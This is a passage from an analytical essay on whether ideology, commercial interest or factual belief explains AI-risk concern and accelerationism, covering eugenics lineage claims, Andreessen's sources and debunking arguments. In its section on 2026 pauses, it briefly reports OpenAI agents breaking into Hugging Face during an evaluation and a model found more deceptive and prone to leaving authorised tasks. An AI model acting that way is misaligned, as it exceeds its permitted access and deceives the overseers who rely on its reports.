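The philosopher David Thorstad has documented more recent contacts with race science, the claim that racial groups differ innately in traits such as intelligence. Many of his examples come from Manifest, a prediction-market festival that attracts many Rationalists and effective altruists. In 2023 the organisers invited Richard Hanania, who had written for white nationalist websites under a pseudonym and had since disavowed those writings. After protests they replaced his talk with a book signing, but he was a special guest the following year. Curtis Yarvin, a programmer and blogger who wants to replace democratic government with an all-powerful chief executive, hosted an unofficial party after the 2024 festival. Thorstad lists further disputed speakers in 2025 and 2026.

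An organiser replied that prediction markets need people who disagree, because every bet needs someone to take the other side, and that the festival was meant to bring opposing views together. That would justify inviting people with unusual opinions, but it doesn't explain why some of the same speakers kept returning.

Thorstad has also written about the blogger Scott Alexander. Some of Alexander's readers complained that Thorstad listed taboo statements without showing that they were false, and that he took seriously a joke in which Alexander imagined himself as president and made Charles Murray, a co-author of *The Bell Curve*, his welfare chief. The complaint about the joke has some force, but Thorstad didn't need to refute the statements, because he was trying to show that such ideas have a place in these circles. Another reader pointed out that Alexander had given some of these claims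 a moderate probability.

This evidence supports Gebru and Torres's claim that discriminatory attitudes exist in these communities, but not their claim that the attitudes result from descent from eugenics. Hanania and Yarvin came from outside and did not inherit their opinions from Huxley through the Extropians. A community that prides itself on discussing anything let them in, and its openness to taboo claims would be enough to explain their presence.

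Being on the guest list also doesn't show that someone is worried about AI. Brian Chau, one of the 2024 speakers on Thorstad's list, argued for acceleration in a Manifest debate about pausing AI. Thorstad also treats race science separately from the question of whether AI is dangerous. He has criticised the arguments for AI risk in separate academic papers, on questions such as how fast self-improving systems could improve.

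### Futurism and Land in Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen lists his own intellectual ancestors, so identifying them takes no archival research. "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" ends with more than fifty "patron saints", whose work he recommends in place of detailed citations. They include Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the founder of Italian Futurism, and Nick Land. The manifesto's text also draws on both.

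Andreessen introduces one passage as a paraphrase of "a manifesto of a different time and place", which is Marinetti's *Manifesto of Futurism* from 1909. Marinetti declared that beauty exists only in struggle and that poetry must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown. Andreessen changed little except to replace "poetry" with "technology". In 1919, Marinetti helped write the Italian Fascists' first programme.

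The passage Andreessen chose is the seventh of Marinetti's eleven points. He left out the ninth, in which Marinetti glorified war as "the world's only hygiene" and declared his scorn for women. Throughout his own manifesto, Andreessen kept Marinetti's love of aggression and conquest but aimed it at nature and stagnation instead of at other people.

Land supplied one of Andreessen's main ideas, the "techno-capital machine", and Andreessen credits him with the term. Land developed this way of thinking at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, when he described capitalism as a runaway process that was using humans to build something that would replace them. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," he wrote in 1994. His far-right politics came later. In 2012 he attacked democracy and equality in "The Dark Enlightenment", a series of essays that drew on Yarvin's blog and became a founding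 text of neoreaction, the movement around Yarvin's ideas.

The idea Andreessen borrowed is therefore older than Land's neoreactionary politics, and Andreessen contradicts those politics in the same manifesto. He writes that technologically strong liberal democracies protect liberty and peace, and that technology is open to people of any race or sex. He also turns Land's machine into something that serves human beings. Critics can reasonably ask why an admirer of liberal democracy would recommend Land in 2023 without warning readers about what Land had become. Andreessen's firm had also invested in Yarvin's software company, but so had Peter Thiel's fund, and Thiel also gave money to Yudkowsky's institute. If funding established descent, neoreaction would be related to both sides of the AI debate.

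Andreessen's other patron saints make his intellectual ancestry harder to describe. They include the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek, the pacifist and socialist Bertrand Russell, and Brad DeLong, an economist who worked in Bill Clinton's Treasury. The list also includes Stewart Brand, as well as Kevin Kelly and Louis Rossetto, who helped shape *Wired*. Turner's history of Brand's circle stops in the late 1990s, but Andreessen links himself to that circle by listing these three. His list is at least as good evidence of descent from the Californian Ideology as from the far right.

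### Land and the founders of e/acc

Critics often assume that "accelerationism" must mean Land's version of it, but the founders of e/acc have distanced themselves from him. Their denial should be treated like Max More's denial of a link to Huxley. More's magazine had once printed Huxley's name, and the e/acc founders' 2022 post contains the phrase "technocapital singularity", which Land had used in 1994. In both cases the later writers clearly picked up the earlier words, perhaps at second or third hand, but it is uncertain how much of the doctrine they adopted.

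Mattie Colquhoun, a writer on accelerationism, thinks that e/acc is market optimism that took accelerationism's name without its philosophy. Land did not promise that acceleration would make people better off, whereas most e/acc supporters expect it to bring abundance. If Colquhoun is right, e/acc is closest to ordinary free-market enthusiasm, and critics who call it a far-right philosophy have been misled by its name.

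Colquhoun's explanation fits Andreessen better than it fits Verdon. Market optimists normally value growth because it benefits people, but in their post the e/acc founders express no particular loyalty to biological life and look forward to minds that may not be human. That is close to what made Land's early writing disturbing, so they share an idea with him. But nothing in the argument from thermodynamics requires neoreaction's hostility to democracy, and the Twitter poll of supporters did not show them leaning right.

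### Turing, Wiener and Good

If fear of AI came from eugenics by way of transhumanism, it should be hard to find in people who had no connection with transhumanism. Alan Turing's remark that machines would eventually take control dates from 1951, the year Huxley first lectured on transhumanism. Turing cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, whose characters destroy their machines for fear of being ruled by them. Butler had first described machines evolving into humanity's masters in an 1863 newspaper article, "Darwin among the Machines". The article was at least partly a joke, but it appeared two years before Galton first wrote about breeding for talent.

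Norbert Wiener contributed the problem of unintended goals in his 1960 essay. He warned that if a machine works too fast for people to intervene, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, added the idea of self-improvement in 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Such a machine would be the last invention humans needed to make, he wrote, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

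These three men had made most of the modern argument before there was a transhumanist movement. Yudkowsky and Bostrom have both quoted Good's paper, so their own citations support this line of descent. It explains where they got the argument better than descent through the Eugenics Society does, because nothing Huxley wrote about human evolution explains how a machine might escape control.

Gebru and Torres can reply that they are explaining a movement and its values, and that Turing, Wiener and Good did not start one. This reply is fair, because the people who turned a scattered worry into institutes, fellowships and research programmes were largely transhumanists. Good was also not especially afraid. He opened his paper by saying that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. An accelerationist could endorse that claim, and the paper is an ancestor of both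 AI risk concern and AI industry optimism.

### Whom the ancestry singles out

Many people's work descends from Galton's. He developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, and a researcher who measures racial bias in a face recognition system today will probably use one of them. John Maynard Keynes helped to run the same eugenics society as Huxley. Huxley was the first director-general of UNESCO, and he wrote in a 1946 pamphlet on its purpose that it should have the eugenic problem examined with great care. Nobody thinks this discredits UNESCO's list of World Heritage Sites, even though on paper UNESCO has a closer tie to eugenics than LessWrong does.

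Transhumanists did inherit from eugenics the ambition to improve human beings biologically, which is a more specific inheritance than a statistical method. Statisticians and UNESCO's present staff do not share that ambition. But it does not distinguish people who fear AI from people who welcome it, since many who fear AI lack the ambition and some who have it want AI developed as fast as possible.

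Descent from Marinetti and Land applies to far fewer people. Very few executives have adapted a Futurist manifesto or credited Land with a central idea. Altman and Amodei did neither in their 2024 essays, so critics cannot simply extend the far-right ancestry they have found for Andreessen to these two.

| Who | Claimed ancestor | Evidence of transmission | What they kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Eugenics, through Huxley and the Extropians | His own posts; he credits Huxley with the word "transhumanism" | Support for voluntary enhancement; a racist claim in 1996, in an email he later repudiated |
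| Yudkowsky | The same | His posts to the Extropians' list | Hope of making people smarter |
| Most people who fear AI | The same | None | Nothing shown |
| Andreessen | Marinetti and Land | He names both and adapts Marinetti's text | Praise of aggression; Land's term for technology and markets |
| Founders of e/acc | Land | Shared vocabulary, though they distance themselves from him | Little attachment to a human future |
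| Altman and Amodei | Marinetti and Land | None | Nothing shown |

Andreessen's borrowing is the best documented in either intellectual lineage, because he names his sources himself and historians don't have to reconstruct them. But he did not adopt their worst politics in the manifesto. The path from Huxley to Bostrom is partly conjecture, though Bostrom's email shows that he once stated a belief that many eugenicists held. Neither lineage includes most of the people who fear AI or most of the people who build it.

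## Can ideology explain what people do about AI?

Yudkowsky wants governments to stop AI research, while Andreessen's firm invests in it. Several critics nevertheless say that people worried about AI and people optimistic about it share one ideology, and that this ideology drives the race to build AGI. The second claim is about influence, so critics need to explain how the ideology affects what people do and make a prediction that could turn out to be false.

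### The case for a single ideology

In Jaiswal's summary, Gebru and Torres describe the AGI utopia and the AGI apocalypse as "two sides of the same coin". Torres developed the idea after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within a week. Many journalists presented the episode as a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists. In the Truthdig article *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres calls their disagreement a family dispute. On a map of ideologies five feet across, Torres would place the two groups about an inch apart and both about three feet from AI ethics.

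Torres supports this by comparing what the two sides have written. William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, writes that if future people are well enough off, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good. Verdon wants humanity to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use, and Toby Ord proposes adding a level to it in his book on existential risk. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman at OpenAI, has called himself a "doomer" who is "basically e/acc" about everything except human-level AI. These statements are good evidence that some leading figures on both sides hope for a similar distant future.

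The science journalist Adam Becker makes a related argument in *More Everything Forever* (2025). *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), a review of the book, explains its central idea of an "ideology of technological salvation". Believers think that if people can align AI with human values and so avoid extinction, technology will take care of everything else. In *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (Hendrix, 2025), Becker says technology leaders are "true believers" whose outlook persuades them that their own interests match humanity's. That is plausible, and Elster would call it wishful thinking, but it makes the effects of belief hard to separate from those of interest.

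The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the industry's power, describes enthusiasm for AI and fear of it as "twin myths" that make AI look powerful and worth investing in. It argues that the promise of AGI gives governments an excuse not to deal with the harm AI is already doing. It says warnings about AGI feed an arms race with China and produce a "Streisand effect", in which trying to suppress something draws more attention to it.

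*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) proposes a financial mechanism. Unlike ordinary hype, which fades when a product disappoints people, "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite date, so nobody can check the promise and investors keep paying. The paper also describes longtermism as an increasingly influential strand of cyberlibertarianism. This description is hard to reconcile with the longtermists who want governments to restrict advanced AI, since cyberlibertarians reject such control.

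Even Brennan, who rejects the TESCREAL label, concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share several assumptions. Both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will be one of the most important technologies, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties want citizens to elect their leaders and be free to criticise them, and would need the term "liberal democracy" to make sense of their arguments.

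### Shared premises and opposite conduct

Brennan's comparison also shows the limits of the single-ideology view. Liberal democracy helps explain why both parties compete in elections, but it can't explain why one of them wants lower taxes. Similarly, if one ideology covers people who would ban AI research and people who would speed it up, something else must explain why they differ.

Torres, the most prominent defender of the single-ideology view, explains the split between the two schools largely by a disagreement about facts. In Truthdig, Torres gives as the main reason that accelerationists think the risk from AGI is tiny, and as a lesser reason that most of them distrust government. Verdon, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero". At the earlier Truthdig event, Torres likewise said that the two schools differ mainly in how likely they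 think it is that AGI will kill everybody.

That disagreement could be enough to produce opposite policies, even if Yudkowsky and Verdon valued every human life equally. On the earlier figures for Andreessen's argument, a year's delay to AI would save lives on balance if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Konstantinou's *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* reports that Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom at 99.5%. On that estimate, the delay would need to remove only a small part of the risk to meet that threshold. If Verdon is right that the risk is practically zero, no delay could reduce it by 0.4 points.

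Gebru and Torres can best reply that the ideology explains the premise both sides share, that AGI is possible and would be momentous. This explanation fits the early years, when few other researchers took AGI seriously.

*The Influence of Ideology on Innovation as Manifesting Imagination* (Hüsig and Bucher, 2025) suggests that ideology could influence what innovators do by acting as a filter that shapes which futures they find desirable and narrows the range they consider. Farrell compares AI's founders to Max Weber's Calvinists, whose fear of damnation made them work hard and save, which helped supply capital for the modern economy. Farrell says only that visions of AGI have "perhaps" spurred the creation of models that would otherwise have seemed too speculative to fund.

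OpenAI's original structure is some evidence that ideology can explain what people do about AI. Farrell writes that its founders put the organisation under a nonprofit board because they did not trust commercial interests to handle AGI. People who wanted only to make money would have had little reason to do that, but it makes sense if the founders really expected AGI.

Farrell also applies the argument to US policy. Farrell concludes from off-the-record conversations that prominent people in the Biden administration expected AI to begin improving itself soon, and that this was the main reason the administration denied China the most advanced chips. Readers can't check those conversations, and ordinary military rivalry could have led to the same policy. AI Now describes an earlier case, in which the Reagan administration spent $1 billion in the 1980s on a programme to advance AI, partly because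 it feared Japanese competition. That programme began before the Extropians had organised, so governments can fund ambitious AI projects without TESCREAL's influence.

### How many people share the premise?

Many people who argue about AI do not expect AGI. In *What the AI debate is really about*, Yglesias (2024) thinks that most supposed optimists are really sceptics about superintelligence. They expect AI to resemble earlier technologies such as social media, and they apply the same opinions to it, such as worry about monopolies or excitement about start-ups. If Yglesias is right, many opponents of AI safety laws don't believe in the danger the laws address, and are not accelerationists. He presents this as an impression from reading and conversation, so we can't use it to estimate how many such people there are.

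In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (2024), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas review the debate between AI ethics and AI safety and reach a similar conclusion. They list questions on which people disagree, including whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether intelligence can be quantified, and whether companies benefit from talk of extinction. Many people give a mix of answers that fits neither camp. But Bristow and colleagues also think one root difference between the camps is how likely they think AI is to escape control. This supports the factual explanation, although the paper also finds that the camps differ in their values, with safety researchers closer to utilitarianism and ethics researchers more concerned with equality.

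Even people who expect AGI may be expecting different things. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) classify definitions of AGI and human-level AI by the values behind them. Mustafa Suleyman and a co-author proposed testing whether a system could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months, while Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine could go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. A program that trades shares very well could pass Suleyman's test and fail Wozniak's. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that sceptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

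AI Now cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They could still have expected AGI to come from other methods. The survey is also out of date. In September 2026, Live Science reported that OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and some of those researchers may have changed their minds since.

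Such results also give people a reason to expect AGI that does not depend on belonging to any community. The single-ideology view therefore better explains who started the race than why so many people take it seriously now.

### What the rival explanations predict

Ideology has two main rivals as an explanation of what people do about AI. One is commercial interest, which includes avoiding lawsuits and looking good to investors. The other is factual belief, meaning that people act on their honest estimates of what AI will do and revise them when the evidence changes. The three explanations often predict the same behavior, but in some situations their predictions differ.

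| Situation | Ideology | Commercial interest | Factual belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on a belief costs money | People accept the cost | People avoid the cost | People accept the cost |
| New evidence of danger appears | People fit it into their existing outlook | People respond if it threatens sales, lawsuits or investment | People revise their estimates and act on them |
| A different party takes power | People keep the same aims | People adapt to the new government | People keep the same estimate of the danger |
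| People share a worldview but disagree about the danger | They act alike | They act alike if they have similar financial stakes | They act differently |

Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* describes both doomers and accelerationists as sincere. This counts against the idea that either side is merely pretending, but it doesn't settle whether ideology explains what they do, because someone can be equally sincere about an ideology and a careful forecast.

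The clearest evidence against commercial interest as an explanation comes from people worried about AI who gave something up. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares away. Kokotajlo had long been active on LessWrong, so either ideology or factual belief could explain his choice. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 is better evidence for factual belief. He left to speak freely about AI's dangers, and even Gebru says he had not belonged to the TESCREAL bundle.

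Such cases are harder to find among optimists, because their beliefs and their interests usually favor the same actions. This does not show that they are insincere, but we can learn little about their motives from their ordinary business decisions.

Factual beliefs about the danger also fail to explain some of what people do. Konstantinou quotes Dario Amodei as saying there is a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly". That is over 60 times the 0.4 percentage points at which a year's delay would start to save lives, though some of the outcomes Amodei has in mind may fall short of extinction. Yet his company, Anthropic, builds some of the most advanced AI in the world. To explain this, we have to add the belief that rivals would carry on if Anthropic stopped. That belief may be true, but it also suits someone who owns a large part of an AI company, so Becker's suspicion is reasonable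 here.

### Executives and the change of government

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI systems. Two years later, with Donald Trump in office and hostile to AI regulation, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before companies released their systems would be "disastrous". Commercial interest predicts this kind of change, but ideology would predict it only if Altman's beliefs had changed when the government did.

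New factual beliefs could explain the change if Altman had learned something relevant in between. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed much better than many Americans had expected, and Farrell quotes Altman's later warning that the United States was "barely ahead" of China. An executive could honestly conclude from this that slow approvals had become more dangerous.

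Amodei faced the same president and the same Chinese competitors as Altman, but in June 2025 he publicly opposed a Republican proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. So neither Trump's election nor DeepSeek forced AI executives to ask for lighter regulation. Amodei may have been more worried than Altman. But Anthropic also sells itself to customers as the careful company, so commercial interest could have led the two men in different directions.

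### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company then paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. It waited longer to resume certain larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and restarted one of them on August 28. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns.

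Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted, only days before OpenAI's announcement, that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. A critic who explained companies' conduct by their ideology would have expected the reverse, because Anthropic has much closer ties to effective altruism. A simple explanation based on commercial interest would have predicted similar behaviour, because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Factual belief explains the difference better, because OpenAI had just seen its own agents break into another company. But the break-in also put OpenAI at risk of lawsuits, which gave it a commercial reason to act that Anthropic did not share.

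OpenAI's decision in September to hold back a model is somewhat harder to explain by commercial interest. Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up at least some sales by holding it back, but customers would not have wanted a deceptive model either, and OpenAI released a successor in November. A better test would be a decision about a model that customers wanted and only the safety team considered dangerous.

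On November 30 Amodei announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which makes it look less like a response to new evidence than OpenAI's pause, and more like a decision based on a long-held view of the danger.

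The delay may also have been a way to look responsible while giving up little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's other decision, to pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, probably cost it more because it meant giving up sales.

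The explanations lead to different predictions about what Anthropic will do next. If it delayed training because of the danger, it should extend the delay past January if the safety work isn't finished, even if OpenAI gains ground. If it mainly wanted to reassure investors and critics, it should restart on time whether or not the work is finished.

### A statement that both camps signed

Twelve days before Amodei's announcement, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The center had also organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The Next Web reported that the signers of the new statement ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

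People can sign the same criticism for opposite reasons, so the shared signatures need not mean that two branches of one ideology are uniting, as supporters of the single-ideology view might think. A safety researcher may object to Anthropic's part in the AI race, while an accelerationist may object to its warnings and think it is using them to get rules that hurt its rivals. The safety researchers' signatures are also hard to reconcile with the idea that shared ideology determines loyalty, since Anthropic is the leading AI company with the closest ties to their community.

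The accusation describes Anthropic's behaviour well, but it doesn't identify the cause. A company that only wanted money could warn about AI while racing to build it, and so could a company that feared AI and believed that stopping alone would achieve nothing. But a company that feared AI should welcome strict rules that bind everybody, because it could then slow down without losing to its competitors. If it only wanted money, it should support rules only when they hurt its rivals more than itself. Amodei's donation to a group that favours AI safeguards fits fear of AI better, though a fuller test would be whether Anthropic supported a law that hurt it more than OpenAI.

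### Does talk of risk serve AI companies?

According to Bristow and colleagues, talk of extinction can benefit AI companies by making their products sound powerful, helping them recruit, attracting investors and shaping regulation in their favour. Two of the mechanisms for shaping regulation lead to opposite predictions. In one, large companies encourage burdensome rules because small competitors can't afford to comply. In the other, companies call for regulation of distant dangers to avoid regulation now. A critic who accepts both can explain either a company's support for a law or its opposition to it, which is the fault that Elster found in Marxist explanations.

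California's SB 1047 provides a test of these mechanisms. The 2024 bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take precautions against catastrophic harm. If large companies wanted burdensome rules, they should have supported it, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Konstantinou notes that many AI leaders who had called for regulation resisted the bill. Their conduct counts against the first mechanism and fits the second. But the second doesn't fit everyone who talks about risk, since Anthropic said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who owned an AI company, supported it.

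The claim that talk of AI risk attracts investment has some support from Anthropic's early history. Most of the company's early funding came from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, who took AI risk seriously. Talk of risk probably helped Anthropic raise money, but it did so because the investor shared the belief. There would be good reason to doubt the claim if companies that warned about extinction found it harder to raise money than equally capable companies that did not.

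None of these benefits explains how the concern began, because Turing and Wiener expressed it decades before any AI company existed to benefit from it. The companies could still have helped the concern persist by hiring and paying people who held it. If so, people who don't depend on the industry for jobs or money should be less worried, yet Yudkowsky and many academics are among the most worried.

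Becker has also called Yudkowsky and Soares "useful idiots", according to Konstantinou, who adds that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks they are accidentally advertising the companies' products. Both claims are about the effects of what Yudkowsky and Soares say. A useful idiot is by definition someone who doesn't intend to help, so the charge gives no reason to think that commercial interest produced their belief. The charge could still be true and important, and researchers could test it by showing people warnings about extinction and then asking whether they were more inclined to use AI, invest in it or support regulating it. If the warnings mainly increased support for regulation, the Streisand effect that AI Now describes would be too weak to matter.

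### Does optimism serve investors?

The mechanism is clearer for optimism than for concern. A venture capital fund buys shares in companies that may not make a profit for years. The shares can gain value before then if later investors expect AI to transform the economy and so pay more for them. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that investors who claim to be safeguarding humanity's future can present an extreme financial risk as a moral duty. Investors therefore have a strong reason to express optimism in public, whatever they privately believe.

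But Belsunces Gonçalves says the industry's promises are too distant for anyone to check, while AI Now complains that companies constantly say AGI is only months or weeks away. Promises with such short deadlines are easy to check, and they should discourage investors if they keep failing. Some of the industry's promises have also come true. For example, executives said that AI would make scientific discoveries, and it has begun to do so. The term "deep hype" may fit talk of settling the galaxy fairly well, but it is a poor fit for a forecast about what AI will do next year.

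A better test would follow the same investors over time. If financial interest produces their optimism, they should become more optimistic after buying shares in AI companies and less optimistic after selling them. Belsunces Gonçalves does not make this comparison; the paper is theoretical and based on selected statements and documents.

Andreessen's investments provide a smaller test. In September 2024, less than a year after he attacked talk of existential risk in his manifesto, his firm and several others invested a combined $1 billion in Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever had co-founded to make superintelligence safe. An investor who put ideology first would probably have avoided such a company. Andreessen may have thought that Sutskever was wrong about the danger but would build something valuable anyway, in which case his optimism was again consistent with his financial interest.

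## What the critiques show about whether the beliefs are true

Andreessen may hold his optimism because he profits from it, and Yudkowsky may owe his fear to the company he kept in the 1990s, but either man could still be right. To conclude otherwise from origins alone would be the genetic fallacy. Critics who want to support the warrant claim without arguing about AI itself need a debunking argument, which usually runs like this:

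1. A certain process led someone to a belief.
2. That process would have led them to the belief whether or not it was true.
3. The belief is therefore unjustified, unless they have independent reasons for it.

Even a successful argument of this kind does not show that the belief is false. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock may happen to be right, but has no good reason for the belief. The exception in step 3 also matters a great deal for AI, because a longtermist whose calculations about future lives turn out to be worthless can still point to the danger to people alive now.

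### When origins undermine a belief

In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, Srinivasan (2019) finds this pattern of argument in the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who said that horses and cattle would paint gods like themselves if they had hands. He implied that the Greeks gave their gods human form only because they were human. Srinivasan calls the alleged defect "alethic indifference", meaning that we have no independent reason to think the process that formed the beliefs tends to produce true ones.

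Accidents of upbringing and education influence most beliefs, so it would be absurd to give up every belief they influence. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) tries to say when such accidents matter. The leading example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers trained at Oxford tended to accept a sharp distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is, while those trained at Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments.

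Vavova compares this with an imaginary experiment. You read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that they used hidden images to prime half the participants to read the data that way, and they won't say which half you were in. You can't argue that you weren't primed on the grounds that pet therapy does work, because that relies on the belief that is in doubt.

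Vavova argues that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason to think they are mistaken, and that this reason must be independent of the belief and the arguments for it. Vavova rejects the stricter rule that people should doubt any belief unless they can show independently that they are reliable, because it leads to a very general scepticism.

Suppose one computer science graduate joins a safety fellowship in Berkeley and another, equally able, joins Narayanan's group at Princeton. Each comes to agree with the people around them. If neither has an independent reason to think their colleagues judge AI better, both should become less confident. The Berkeley graduate could regain some confidence from evidence that Berkeley researchers' past forecasts were more accurate, since that evidence doesn't assume that AI is dangerous.

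An investor has a more specific reason for doubt. In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues ran experiments in which students read the same file on a road accident and played either the injured person or the defendant. Those playing the injured person predicted that a judge would award much more money than those playing the defendant did, even though the researchers paid for accurate predictions. An investor who learns of these results should trust a hopeful forecast about their own shares less, though Vavova offers no general formula for how much less.

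Srinivasan doubts that debunking arguments can do even this much against someone who stands by the belief. Imagine a critic who tells Srinivasan that leftist teachers instilled her feminism. She answers that her method is to reflect on women's experiences with the help of feminist theory, not simply to believe what she was taught. The critic replies that she is assuming that feminism is true when she calls this a better method. Srinivasan sees no neutral way to decide which description of her method is right. Similarly, people who fear AI will say that they studied the arguments on LessWrong, while a critic will say that they were indoctrinated there. We would have to judge the arguments to tell whether these people were educated or indoctrinated.

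Debunkers also risk refuting themselves. Srinivasan thinks their best hope is the principle that knowledge must come from a method that could not easily have led to error. She observes that philosophers who trained at Oxford in recent years are much more likely to accept this principle. If accidents of education undermine beliefs, they also undermine belief in the principle.

Srinivasan's doubts apply most strongly to morality, religion and metaphysics, where people can share all the evidence and still disagree. She contrasts these with the case of William Paley, who thought God had designed living things and died before Darwin published. Paley would probably have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence. Beliefs about what AI systems can do are more like Paley's, because new evidence about them arrives every month. Whether a superintelligence would kill everyone is harder to check,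 but some steps in the argument can be tested.

Some people who fear AI also try to debunk their opponents. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) classifies sceptical arguments by the "type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion", and aims to reveal the critics' motivations. The classification assumes that the sceptics are wrong. It also answers many of the arguments directly, and those answers would be just as good or bad without the labels.

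### What an alarm or a promise is worth

A numerical example can show the difference between removing evidence for a belief and refuting it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk from AI is high, then learns that a community of researchers has raised the alarm. If the community had a 60% chance of doing so if the risk were high and a 20% chance if it were low, the alarm is three times as likely when the risk is high.

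In 100 such situations, the risk would be high in 10 and low in 90. The community would raise the alarm in 6 of the high-risk situations and 18 of the low-risk ones. Of those 24 alarms, 6 would be correct, so an alarm should raise the reader's estimate of the probability that the risk is high from 10% to 25%.

Now suppose a critic shows that the community's ideology would lead it to raise the alarm 60% of the time whatever the risk. It would then raise 6 correct alarms and 54 false ones, so 10% of its alarms would be correct. This justifies returning to the 10% estimate but not going lower. To justify a lower estimate, the critic would have to show that the community is more likely to raise the alarm when the risk is low, or offer evidence about AI itself.

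| Chance of an alarm if risk is high | Chance of an alarm if risk is low | Reader's estimate after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 25% |
| 80% | 60% | 13% |
| 60% | 60% | 10% |

The middle row represents a community that is strongly biased towards alarm but still somewhat responsive to the facts. Most of the evidence for Gebru and Torres's critique supports something like this row more than the bottom one. It is much easier to show that an ideology makes people readier to see danger than to show that they would see it whether or not it was there.

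Tracing a belief's history can also prevent double counting. If a second community raised the alarm independently, and its alarm were also three times more likely when the risk was high than when it was low, the reader should move from 25% to 50%. If it only repeated what the first had said, the reader should stay at 25%. Bengio's case falls between these two. He talked to Tegmark before becoming alarmed, but his concern is still partly independent of the longtermists' because he knew enough about neural networks to reject a bad argument about them.

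The same reasoning applies to an investor who promises that AI will bring abundance for everyone. Suppose a reader thinks this is 30% likely, and the investor would promise it with a probability of 95% if it were true and 90% if it were false. Hearing the promise should raise the reader's estimate only to about 31%. If the investor conspicuously declined to make it, the estimate should fall to about 18%, because declining is twice as likely if the promise is false (10%) as if it is true (5%). When someone's opinions are this predictable, a change of mind is far more informative than another repetition, so we would also learn more from Yudkowsky announcing that he had stopped worrying than from his next warning.

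We can partly judge from their record how far the people who fear AI would raise the alarm whether or not the danger was real. In February 2019 OpenAI, which then had close ties to effective altruists, withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. On the other hand, people with transhumanist sympathies are usually enthusiastic about new technology, and Yudkowsky began by wanting to build superintelligence. Gebru and Torres would answer that his ideology always allowed for an apocalypse. But if it allowed for both hope and fear, it does not explain why he moved from one to the other.

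### Three arguments against concern about extinction

Readers who set aside where the beliefs came from still have to judge the arguments. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs three arguments that often appear in the press. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, so the paper's leanings are clear. But it lays out each argument in numbered premises, which lets readers check the reasoning.

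According to the **distraction argument**, talk of extinction distracts people from the harm that AI is doing now because it increases investment in AI, lets executives dominate policy debates, shifts companies' public statements towards future risks and leads politicians to legislate for the future.
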